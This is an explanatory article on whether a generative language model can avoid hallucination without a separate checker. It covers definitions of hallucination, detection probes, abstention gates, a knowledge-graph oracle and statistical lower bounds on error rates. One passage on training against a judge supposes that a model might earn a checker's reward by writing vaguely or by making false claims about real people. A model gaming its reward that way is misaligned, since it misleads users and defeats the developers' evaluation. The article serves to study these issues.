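# Can a generative model avoid hallucination without a discriminative add-on?

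## What are a generative model, a discriminative add-on and a hallucination?

A large language model is a program that produces text by drawing words from probabilities that its developers have fitted to a very large body of writing. The text is usually fluent and often correct, but some of it is false, and the false parts read just like the true ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

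One common remedy for hallucination is to add a second model that checks each of the first model's answers and blocks the ones that look wrong. Statisticians call this second kind of model discriminative, because it sorts answers rather than generating them. Coppola (2024), in *Logical Discrete Graphical Models Must Supplement Large Language Models for Information Synthesis*, claims that a generative model built on logic can avoid hallucination "without even needing a discriminative stage at all". The claim is hard to assess as it stands, because researchers use nearly all of its terms in more than one way.

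### Generating and discriminating

A generative model is a probability distribution over data. For example, it can assign a probability p(x) to every possible sentence x, so a computer can draw new sentences from it. A discriminative model takes x as given and returns the probability of a label, p(label | x). It does not model how x arises, so it cannot generate x.

Suppose the data are two true sentences, "Ana lives in Rome" and "Ben lives in Oslo". A crude generative model might capture that each name and each city has a probability of 1/2, but miss which name goes with which city. It then gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four sentences, two of which are false. A discriminative model would take "Ana lives in Oslo" as its input and return the probability that the sentence is valid, say 0.05. Fitting this model requires false sentences labelled "error", which the generative model did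 not need.

Kalai and colleagues generalize this sorting task as the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the examples are valid texts, labeled + ("There are 2 D's in LADDER"), and half are errors drawn uniformly at random, labeled − ("There are 3 L's in SPELL").

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are the textbook pair of generative and discriminative models. Naive Bayes assumes that the input's features are independent within each class, estimates the joint probability of input and label, and then uses Bayes' rule to predict the label. Logistic regression directly fits the probability of the label given the input. According to *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023), Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan proved in 2001 that logistic regression reaches a lower error than naive Bayes with unlimited data but needs more examples to get near that error. *Discriminative classification with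 generative features* (2025) concludes that naive Bayes should do better only on small samples.

The line between the two types is also less firm than textbooks suggest. Azeraf (2020), in *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier*, shows that naive Bayes fits the definition of a discriminative classifier if one computes with it differently. Similarly, a language model can be used to judge text, since anyone can read off the probability it gives to a sentence and treat a low value as a warning. "Discriminative add-on" therefore means only a separate component that classifies, scores or filters what a generator produces. A typical one scores ten candidate answers and returns the best one, or none.

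### How a language model produces text

Nobody could write down a probability for every possible text. A language model gets round this by splitting each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and multiplying conditional probabilities:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. The program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. With the crude model above, the program draws "Ana" with probability 1/2, "lives" and "in" with probability 1 each, and "Oslo" with probability 1/2, so it produces the false sentence with probability 1/4. A better model that used the whole prefix would give "Rome" probability 1 after "Ana lives in", so the false sentence would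 never appear. When a user asks a question, the question is the start of the text, called the prompt c, and the model defines a distribution p(r | c) over responses r.

Kalai and colleagues think it is a mistake, at least statistically, to attribute hallucination to this word-by-word procedure. Any distribution over texts implies a next-word distribution for every prefix, so writing p(x) as the product above does not restrict it. Human speakers also produce one word at a time.

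Developers build these systems in two stages. Pretraining fits the distribution to a large corpus and produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model, often using ratings of its answers from people or other models.

### What counts as "on its own"

A generator can do without a discriminative component in three senses of decreasing strength.

In the *strict* sense, a model is on its own if it learns only from examples of text, and nobody labels errors or judges outputs at any stage. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) analyses such a learner, which sees a number of samples from a "faithful demonstrator", a source that never produces a falsehood, and has to output a distribution. A base model that has only been pretrained is also on its own in this sense.

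In the *training-only* sense, labelled errors, ratings or rewards may shape the model's parameters during training, but the model only samples when it answers. A chatbot tuned with human feedback fits this sense, even if a discriminative model supplied the rewards.

The *single-model* sense is the weakest because it rules out only a separate component at answer time. The generator may still check its own drafts, for example by answering the same question several times and comparing the results.

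Anything that meets the strict sense also meets the other two. Coppola's claim is most naturally read in the strict sense, because the "discriminative stage" he wants to drop is a stage of training, the fine-tuning that follows generative pretraining. A hand-built knowledge base, an explicit store of facts and rules that a system treats as given, is hard to classify. It doesn't score outputs, so it is not an add-on, but somebody had to judge each fact before entering it. Later sections sort each proposal by these three senses.

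### Calibration, breadth and abstention

A generator can reach a hallucination rate of zero in ways that nobody would want, and describing what it loses by doing so requires three more concepts.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

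Kalai and colleagues use a weaker version of calibration for whole texts. They take all the texts to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold, and compare the set's total probability under the model with its total probability under the training distribution. The gap, δ, measures miscalibration at that threshold. They argue that pretraining tends to make δ small. They also reprint OpenAI's plots showing that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and note that post-training can make a model less calibrated.

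Breadth is the ability to produce all, or nearly all, valid outputs. Suppose the example also includes a third fact, "Cleo lives in Lima", which no training sentence states. A model that only repeats its two training sentences never produces a falsehood, but it never produces the sentence about Cleo either. Wu and colleagues observe that any learner that reproduces its training set cannot hallucinate if the data is truthful, but does not generalize.

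Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid, so a model that always gives it makes no errors, though it is useless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same work for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. That is correct, but a model that abstains can still fail at its task. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a web agent whose internal picture of a page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent reports uncertainty, it avoids a false statement but still doesn't submit the form. So a low hallucination rate means little unless we also know how often the model answers.

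### Three definitions of hallucination

According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" first meant, in machine translation research, a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied the word to any passage that the source document does not support, whether or not the passage is true. With general-purpose chatbots, it came to cover factual errors of every kind.

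These uses can contradict each other. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on open-domain questions may call it correct. Three definitions matter for whether a generator can avoid hallucination on its own.

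The *falsehood* definition compares outputs with the facts. Wu and colleagues let T be the set of true statements among all possible sentences and define the hallucination rate of a model p as

hall(p, T) = Pr(x ∉ T), for x drawn from p.

The crude model of Ana and Ben has a rate of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The definition takes T as given and does not specify how to find out what is in it, which suits the learnability theorems that build on it. Kalai and colleagues measure nearly the same quantity but restrict it to plausible strings, which excludes gibberish. Their journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses the phrase "confident, plausible falsehoods".

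The *support* definition concerns whether an output is supported by the information the model was given. For Coppola (2024), a hallucination is an answer that a human evaluator judges not to be "supported by the training set". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, uses a more detailed version, in which an output is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data (extrinsic) or with the text in the prompt (intrinsic), whether or not it is factually accurate. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer was wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model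 answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues prefer this definition because people can dispute what the facts are, whereas the training data are well defined. But the data are hard to search, and the benchmark has to assume that the major models trained on Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues object more fundamentally that a generator limited to what its training data support is a retrieval system and loses the capacity for new insight that made generation attractive.

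The *probability* definition applies to systems that state degrees of belief. In Coppola's (2026) *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, a knowledge base K and observed evidence E together determine a correct probability, P_true(j), for each proposition j. A system hallucinates at j if its output belief, b(j), differs from P_true(j). Suppose K and E make it 70 per cent probable that a shop has a product in stock. An output of 0.7 is then correct and an output of 0.9 is a hallucination, whether or not the product is actually in stock. The definition has no tolerance, so strictly 0.71 is a hallucination too.

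The table applies the three definitions to five outputs, on the assumption that the knowledge base contains what the training text states.

| Output | Falsehood | Support | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a false date from a source | Yes | No | No |
| Guesses a stranger's birthday with full confidence and happens to be right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Describes "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, as a real one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
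| Draws a true conclusion that follows from the training texts but appears in none of them | No | Depends on whether inference counts as support | No |
| Gives 99 per cent to a true statement that the knowledge base makes 70 per cent probable | No | No | Yes |

The false date in the top row matters most for the later claims, because a faithful answer from a false source is a hallucination only on the falsehood definition. A designer can therefore build a generator that never departs from its source and prove that it does not hallucinate on the support or probability definition, yet it will still repeat the source's falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that true training data cannot support a false output, so if the source contains no errors, every falsehood is also unsupported. An unsupported output can still be true, as the lucky birthday guess shows.

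Coppola moved from the support definition in 2024 to the probability definition in 2026. Relying on the new definition, Coppola claims in the later paper that there is no fact of the matter about whether a language model's outputs are correct unless the model is grounded, meaning that its statements are tied to definite entries in a knowledge base. This is at least arguable on the probability definition, since without K there is no P_true to compare with, but it is wrong on the falsehood definition. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that, with no documents to consult, names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won, so the answer is false whether or not the model has access to the record.

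The choice of definition also affects what benchmark scores mean. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual accuracy, and that nobody has established whether the models' training data contain all the answers. A wrong answer on these sets may therefore not be a hallucination in the support sense. *HalluWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models in small artificial worlds, where the correct answer is known by construction. Frontier models made almost no errors about what they could observe directly, but they did make errors about earlier observations and the consequences of actions.

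Where no author's own definition is at issue, "hallucination" from here on means a plausible output that is false.

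## Why keep the model generative instead of adding a checker?

Developers can respond to hallucination by adding a checker without changing the generator. Checkers reduce the number of false statements that reach the user, but the generator is just as likely to produce them as before. Checkers also block true statements and depend on labels or databases that somebody has to supply. These drawbacks are one reason to prefer a purely generative design, and another is that a generator can do things a checker can't.

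### Learning from unlabelled text

A generative model can learn from any text, because the text itself supplies the next word the model should have predicted. Compression is one way to measure how much the model has learned. If a model gives a text x the probability p(x), a program can use the model to store x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so a model that predicts better also compresses better.

Suppose a model is trained on two true sentences, "Ana lives in Rome" and "Ben lives in Oslo". A crude model that ignores which city goes with which name gives each sentence a probability of 1/4, so each takes 2 bits to encode. A model that has learned the pairing gives each a probability of 1/2, so each takes 1 bit. The crude model needs the extra bit because it gives half its probability to two false sentences. In this small case, training a model to compress the text also trains it to stop producing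 falsehoods. *The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (Coppola, 2024) counts compression among the things its logical model shares with large language models. But this training only helps with facts that the text contains. No training sentence states where Cleo lives, so getting her city right doesn't help a model compress the text.

A checker learns much less from each example than a generative model does. A label of "valid" or "error" carries at most one bit, and somebody has to produce it. The scarcity of labels was the original reason for pretraining language models on raw text. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues noted in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, that unlabelled text is abundant while labelled data for specific tasks is scarce. They therefore trained the model generatively on a large corpus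 and then fine-tuned it discriminatively on each task.

Those tasks included document classification, question answering and textual entailment, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, given "Ana lives in Rome" and "Ana lives in Italy", the model should return the label "follows". This is supervised training for a task and has little to do with filtering out the model's own false statements.

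Coppola claims that a logical model can avoid hallucination without a discriminative stage. He describes discriminative fine-tuning as the earliest method of controlling language models, in which a discriminative model sits on top of the pretrained one "to predict a certain task". He says it did not completely prevent hallucinations, and cites only OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 paper. But task training was not designed to prevent hallucinations, so its failure to do so is not evidence against checkers. Read literally, his claim is only that his model can skip supervised task training. His argument for it goes further, because if it worked, a checker would have no hallucinations left to catch.

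### The argument from causes

Coppola thinks language models hallucinate because they do not understand causality. He concludes that a model "both sensible and aware of causality cannot hallucinate", because it could explain its reasoning and would return only answers that valid reasoning supports.

His own model is a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each statement depends on the statements that would explain it. It supports inference in both directions, from rain to a wet street and from a wet street to probable rain. Users can also trace which statements led to its answer. They can't do this with a simple classifier that returns 0.05 for "Ana lives in Oslo", so they can't tell whether the low score reflects a contrary record or just an unusual combination of words.

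The argument depends mostly on the word "sensible". Suppose the network contains the rule that people usually live in the city where their employer has its office, and Ana works remotely from Rome for a firm in Oslo. The network infers that she probably lives in Oslo and can trace that inference to the rule and her employer. If it then gives the most likely city as its answer, the answer has an explanation but is false. Under the support definition that Coppola used in 2024, this may not count as a hallucination, but the answer is still little help to someone who needs Ana's address.

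Coppola also points out that his model is consistent, meaning that P(x) + P(not x) = 1 for every question x. This rules out contradictions, but a consistent network can still give 0.9 to "Ana lives in Oslo" and 0.1 to its negation when Ana lives somewhere else.

A checker that consults a database can also provide reasons, by logging which entries it used. And Coppola's network is itself partly discriminative, since the learned formula that turns a statement's possible reasons into a probability has the same form as logistic regression.

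### What a filter changes

Suppose a generator produces a falsehood with probability h, and a checker passes a share k of the true outputs and a share m of the false ones. Among the outputs that reach the user, the share of falsehoods is

h′ = hm / (hm + (1 − h)k)

With h = 0.2, k = 0.9 and m = 0.3, h′ is 0.06/0.78, or about 8 per cent. If the same checker is used with a generator that is wrong 70 per cent of the time, h′ is 0.21/0.48, or about 44 per cent. Unless the checker misses nothing (m = 0), h′ still depends heavily on the quality of the generator.

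The falsehoods that remain are the ones this checker cannot recognize, so running it again catches few or none of them. A filter also cannot add a sentence that the generator never produces, such as "Cleo lives in Lima".

A perfect filter would not reduce breadth, because it would keep all the true outputs in their original proportions. A checker reduces breadth when it rejects true statements unevenly, for instance because it has good information about famous people and poor information about everyone else.

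### Is judging easier than generating?

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised researchers not to solve a more general problem as a step towards the one they care about. By this reasoning, someone who only needs labels should learn to assign them directly, without first modelling how the data arise. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) quote this advice and describe a consensus at the time that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable to generative ones. They tested that consensus by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression.

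Logistic regression and naive Bayes both learn a linear rule, which adds up a weight for each feature of the input and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best linear rule, so naive Bayes cannot do better.

With limited data the order can reverse. Logistic regression fits its weights jointly, which for n features takes a number of examples roughly proportional to n. Naive Bayes only estimates about 2n separate frequencies, such as how often a given word occurs in valid texts. The chance that any one estimate is far off shrinks exponentially with the number of examples m. The chance that at least one is far off is therefore at most about 2n·e^(−cm), for some constant c, and m only has to grow in proportion to log n to keep this small. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n. Ng and Jordan show that good estimates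 lead to good predictions if, roughly, a fair share of the features are relevant to the label. In their experiments on 15 standard datasets, naive Bayes often did better with few examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it with more, as predicted.

*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* points out that the proof assumes logistic regression can directly minimize the number of mistakes on the training set, which is impractical.

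The pattern nonetheless reappears in more powerful models. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that generative classifiers built from recurrent networks, the main language technology before transformers, ended with higher error rates than discriminative ones but reached their final rates faster. The generative classifiers did substantially better when the data shifted, for instance when a class had no training examples. The pattern is less uniform for transformers. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared several generative and discriminative architectures on text classification and found that the trade-off varies with the architecture and the way it learns.

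All of these studies compare classifiers, so they do not show which approach produces better text. They suggest that a discriminative checker is a good choice for judging outputs when labelled errors are plentiful and resemble those that occur in use. When labels are scarce or the errors keep changing, a generative model has the advantage even for this task.

A more general argument for checkers is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, which is true of some problems but much less true of arbitrary facts. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 works is quick. To check whether a stranger's birthday is 3 July, a checker needs the correct date, and a generator that had it could have given it in the first place. A checker for such facts helps mainly when it has a source that the generator lacks, or when it can detect signs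 that the generator is guessing.

### Probes that flag invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a checker that looks for signs of guessing. They asked language models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then marked each of these entities as supported or not. With the marks as labels, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations while it writes. For each token i the probe computes

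pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is a list of numbers from a layer near the end of the network, w and b are the probe's learned parameters, and σ converts the result to a probability. The score of an entity is the highest score of any of its tokens. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small adjustments to the generator's own weights.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the stronger probe reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen invented entity higher than a randomly chosen supported one 90 per cent of the time. The plain probe reached 0.87. Semantic entropy, a popular method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

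Even with an AUC of 0.90, the stronger probe misses many invented entities. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of supported entities, it finds roughly 70 per cent of the invented ones. These are the values of k and m in the example above, so if one entity in five is invented, about 8 per cent of the entities that pass the filter are still invented.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Whenever a token's score crossed a threshold, the system stopped and said it did not know. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B answered about 80 per cent of the questions, and fewer than 30 per cent of those answers were correct. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers call this impractical for real use.

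The labels are another weak point. A human annotator agreed with Claude's marks on 84 per cent of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities. The procedure also treats an entity as invented when the search finds too little information to decide. A real but obscure person can therefore be labelled a fabrication in the training data, which is the kind of uneven rejection that would reduce breadth.

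Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on a mixture of both worked on medical questions that weren't in their training data, and even on mathematics problems, where there are no entities to flag. This suggests that they detect something more general than invented names.

Probes also worked on text from other models, with AUCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, but every probe did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state true facts that a smaller detector lacks the knowledge to verify. If so, a checker needs about as much knowledge as the generator it checks, which fits the birthday example. The method also does not target false relations between real things, such as "Ana lives in Oslo" when Ana is a real person who lives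 elsewhere.

### A gate that measures support

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a checker that needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. It computes a support deficit,

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority, P measures how similar the answer remains when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents in the prompt. If S exceeds 0.55, the system abstains. The composite version adds an instruction in the prompt to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and it withholds the answer if either the model declines or the gate closes.

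Each of three OpenAI models received 50 questions, only ten of which could be answered from the documents in the prompt. Hintsanen counts any answer to the other 40 as a hallucination, even if it is true. The table gives the resulting hallucination rates.

| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
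| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination requires both the instruction and the gate, but the figures only weakly support this. On the two GPT-4o models, the instruction did just as well without the gate, and on GPT-3.5-turbo the gate made a difference of one question in 50. The composite system needs about 22 model calls per question, while the instruction adds only one sentence to the prompt and needs no separate component.

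The gate failed badly on questions where two documents contradicted each other, letting the GPT-4o models answer 70 per cent of them. The models consistently followed one document, so their answers agreed with each other, remained stable under rephrasing and used words from the prompt. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers are A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, which give S = 0.54, just below the threshold. With the instruction, the models caught these conflicts but also refused one of the ten answerable questions.

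The gate did better in a second test, which used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without any documents. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 of them with the instruction alone and none with the gate. But this test also counted every answer as a hallucination, so a gate that blocked all answers, including correct ones, would have scored 100 per cent.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

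Some developers want a guarantee that at most, say, 1 per cent of the answers a system gives are wrong. They can get one by testing the gate on labelled questions. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the system makes no errors on n answered questions, the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95 per cent confidence. A bound of 1 per cent therefore requires 299 answered questions with no errors. In Hintsanen's test, the composite system answered only nine of the 50 questions on each of the GPT-4o models. Even if the questions had been a random sample of real use, which they were not, nine answers with no errors would give a bound of only about 28 per cent.

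Such a guarantee applies to questions like those in the test, and the labels define what counts as an error. If the labels are as noisy as those for the entity probes, the guarantee is more about matching the labels than about being correct. It also sets no minimum for how often the system answers, so a developer can meet almost any target by making the gate stricter, though this reduces the system's breadth.

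### The Licensing Oracle

Another kind of checker compares each claim with a database. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) presents its checker, the Oracle, as an architectural solution that builds truth into the generative process. The system first retrieves relevant facts from a knowledge graph, a database of statements such as "the Colorado River traverses the state of Colorado", and adds them to a language model's prompt. After the model writes an answer, another program extracts its claims. The Oracle looks up each claim in the graph and tests it against rules, for instance that a river's source must lie higher than its mouth. If any claim fails, the system replaces the whole answer with "I don't know".

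For this question, the Oracle counts as a discriminative add-on because it is a separate component that accepts or rejects what the unchanged language model writes. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a later paper about the same system, calls the Oracle "an external validation system" and reduces the transformer to a "linguistic generator".

On questions about rivers in the United States, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1 per cent correctly without help and 89.5 per cent with ordinary document retrieval. The system with the Oracle scored 89.1 per cent. So nearly all of the gain in correct answers came from giving the generator better information before it wrote. The Oracle instead turned wrong answers into refusals. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that it gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not support, and that it was right every time it abstained.

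These perfect scores follow almost directly from the definitions. The Oracle abstains when a claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, and the researchers count an abstention as correct when the graph does not support the claim. They also assume the program extracts every claim perfectly, which removes the most obvious way for the system to fail. On the one test whose result the definitions do not determine, the Oracle rejected only half of the claims that violated its rules.

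Ackermann and Emanuilov also ran each condition only once, and the number of questions varies between conditions for no stated reason. A language model filled in about 15 per cent of the graph's attributes, so the system may be checking some of one model's output against another model's guesses. Even without those attributes, the Oracle would pass any error in the graph and block any true claim missing from it. It checks claims one at a time and cannot yet confirm a conclusion that follows from several facts.

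If a company has a complete and accurate product database, a system that only makes claims found in it is still useful, even if it refuses a few questions. The system is much less suitable for open-ended questions, where no such database exists.

### Training the generator against a judge

Developers can also use a checker during post-training, with its ratings as rewards. The generator then needs no filter when it answers, but it learns to produce whatever the checker rates highly, whether or not it is true. For instance, if the reward came from a probe that flags only invented entities, a model could earn it by writing vaguely or by making false claims about real people. None of the three systems above uses its checker as a reward, so their results do not show how large this effect would be.

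Post-training also seems to make models' outputs less varied. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites studies in which post-trained models showed less conceptual and linguistic diversity than their base models, did worse at open-ended creative tasks and at behaving randomly, and concentrated their probability on a narrower range of continuations. According to the survey, the loss of diversity comes from the composition of the post-training data, and changing the sampling settings does not reverse it.

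This position paper summarizes other people's measurements, and its own experiment does not compare models before and after post-training. In that experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, and by default it made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. Rios-Sialer also notes that generative models tend to overproduce the most common patterns in their data even before post-training, so leaving out the judge would not guarantee breadth. Some loss of variety is welcome, since a model that stops inventing three different birthdays for the same person becomes less diverse but more accurate. Only a loss of variety among valid answers would count against post-training, and general diversity scores do not isolate that loss.

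The evidence that post-training harms calibration is thinner still, since the OpenAI plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint concern GPT-4, a model from 2023.

A checker that only reads the generator's activations avoids these side effects. The plain probe of Obeso and colleagues does not change the generator's output distribution. Their stronger probe can, because it adjusts the generator's weights, but on Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, a penalty for changes in the output almost eliminated the shift, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.89. With little or no penalty, some versions of the model became more willing to admit uncertainty, although they were trained only to detect invented entities. The researchers noticed this but did not measure it systematically.

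## Why does a generative model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

A language model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true, because no text contains all the facts. To predict text well, the model has to give some probability to true statements that were not in its training text. It often cannot distinguish these from false statements, so it gives some probability to those too. Other falsehoods come from the training text itself, as when a model trained on pages about conspiracy theories repeats the theories.

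In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower bound on the hallucination rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general bound by using the generator as a classifier. Both bounds apply to any learning algorithm.

### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if no rule determines it. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, which a model can only learn from a text that mentions it. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen it.

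Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, and a model can be good at predicting sentences about lunch but still be bad at writing true ones. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful even though it has no information about what the user ate. If the keyboard's model writes reports of people's lunches from scratch, nearly all will describe meals that never happened.

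### Counting the facts that appear once

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates how much probability a good predictor should leave for facts it has not seen. Suppose a training set has ten sentences, each stating somebody's birthday. Einstein's appears four times, Marie Curie's three times, and Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's once each. The estimate divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of sentences, which gives 3/10, so about 30 per cent of further sentences from the same source should state a birthday that is not among the five.

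This works because the next sentence will come from the same source as the first ten. If we remove one of the ten at random, there is a three in ten chance that none of the other nine states the same birthday, so the next sentence should state a new fact about that often. With only ten sentences the estimate is crude, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sentences.

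Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears once a monofact, and the estimate is the monofact rate. This rate is the share of sentences that state a monofact, not the share of distinct facts that are monofacts. In the example, three of the five distinct birthdays appear once, which is 60 per cent, but the monofact rate is 30 per cent because there are ten sentences. Kalai and colleagues are imprecise about this when they say that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

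### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala then assume that the model is calibrated. By this they mean that all the statements to which the model gives the same probability have, on average, that probability in the source. For example, if the model gives 200 statements a probability of 1/1,000 each, those statements must together make up 20 per cent of what the source states. The definition treats all wordings of a fact as one statement. Calibration of single words would not be enough, because old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that way but mostly produced gibberish.

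Suppose that 30 per cent of the source's statements are facts missing from the training data. The model can't distinguish these facts from false statements that are also missing, so it gives every unseen statement about the same probability. If the model is calibrated, those probabilities add up to about 30 per cent, as they do in the source. Far more of the unseen statements are false than true, so nearly all of that 30 per cent goes to falsehoods.

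With a probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of training data, Kalai and Vempala show that

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Miscalibration here is the distance between the model's distribution and the nearest distribution that is calibrated on the same groups of statements. The third term is tiny if false statements vastly outnumber facts, and the last term is 0.007 for a million documents. There is also a proof that nearly calibrated models cannot be guaranteed to hallucinate at a rate above the monofact rate, so the lower bound is about as high as it can be.

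A model that only repeats its ten training sentences never hallucinates, but it assigns them a total probability of 100 per cent when they make up only about 70 per cent of the source. Its miscalibration is therefore about 0.3, which cancels the monofact rate of 0.3.

The bound varies widely between kinds of facts. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of its lunch reports. Titles of scholarly articles usually appear many times, in indexes, on CVs and on university websites, so their monofact rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that this is not statistically necessary and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, so a better generator could stop inventing references without a checker.

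### Using the generator as a classifier

Kalai and Vempala's bound only covers arbitrary facts that a model states without a prompt. To cover errors of all kinds, Kalai and colleagues relate generation to the Is-It-Valid problem of sorting valid texts from errors. They start with a finite set of plausible texts, which they divide into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in these sets. The training distribution p gives probability only to valid texts. The base model p̂ ("p-hat") is an approximation to p, and its error rate is

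err = p̂(E),

the total probability it gives to errors.

The valid half of the Is-It-Valid examples comes from p, and the other half are uniformly random errors. To turn the base model into a classifier, one looks up the probability p̂(x) it gives to a text x and labels x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Let A be the set of texts above the threshold, and err_iiv the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong. The last symbol, δ, is the calibration gap introduced earlier, measured at this threshold:

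δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

The result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

One can derive it by looking at the two mistakes the classifier can make, which are to reject a valid text outside A and to accept an error inside A. Each half of the examples has weight 1/2, so

2 · err_iiv = (1 − p(A)) + |E ∩ A|/|E|

where E ∩ A is the set of errors inside A. The model gives each of those errors a probability above 1/|E|, so the last fraction is at most p̂(E ∩ A), the probability that the model produces one of them.

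By the definition of δ, 1 − p(A) is at most 1 − p̂(A) + δ, where 1 − p̂(A) is the model's total probability for texts outside A. Those texts are either errors or valid texts with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so the valid ones together add at most |V|/|E|. The probabilities of errors inside and outside A sum to err, so adding everything up gives 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

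### One unknown birthday

Suppose a model has to state the birthday of a person who does not appear in its training data. Ignoring leap years, one date is correct and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365.

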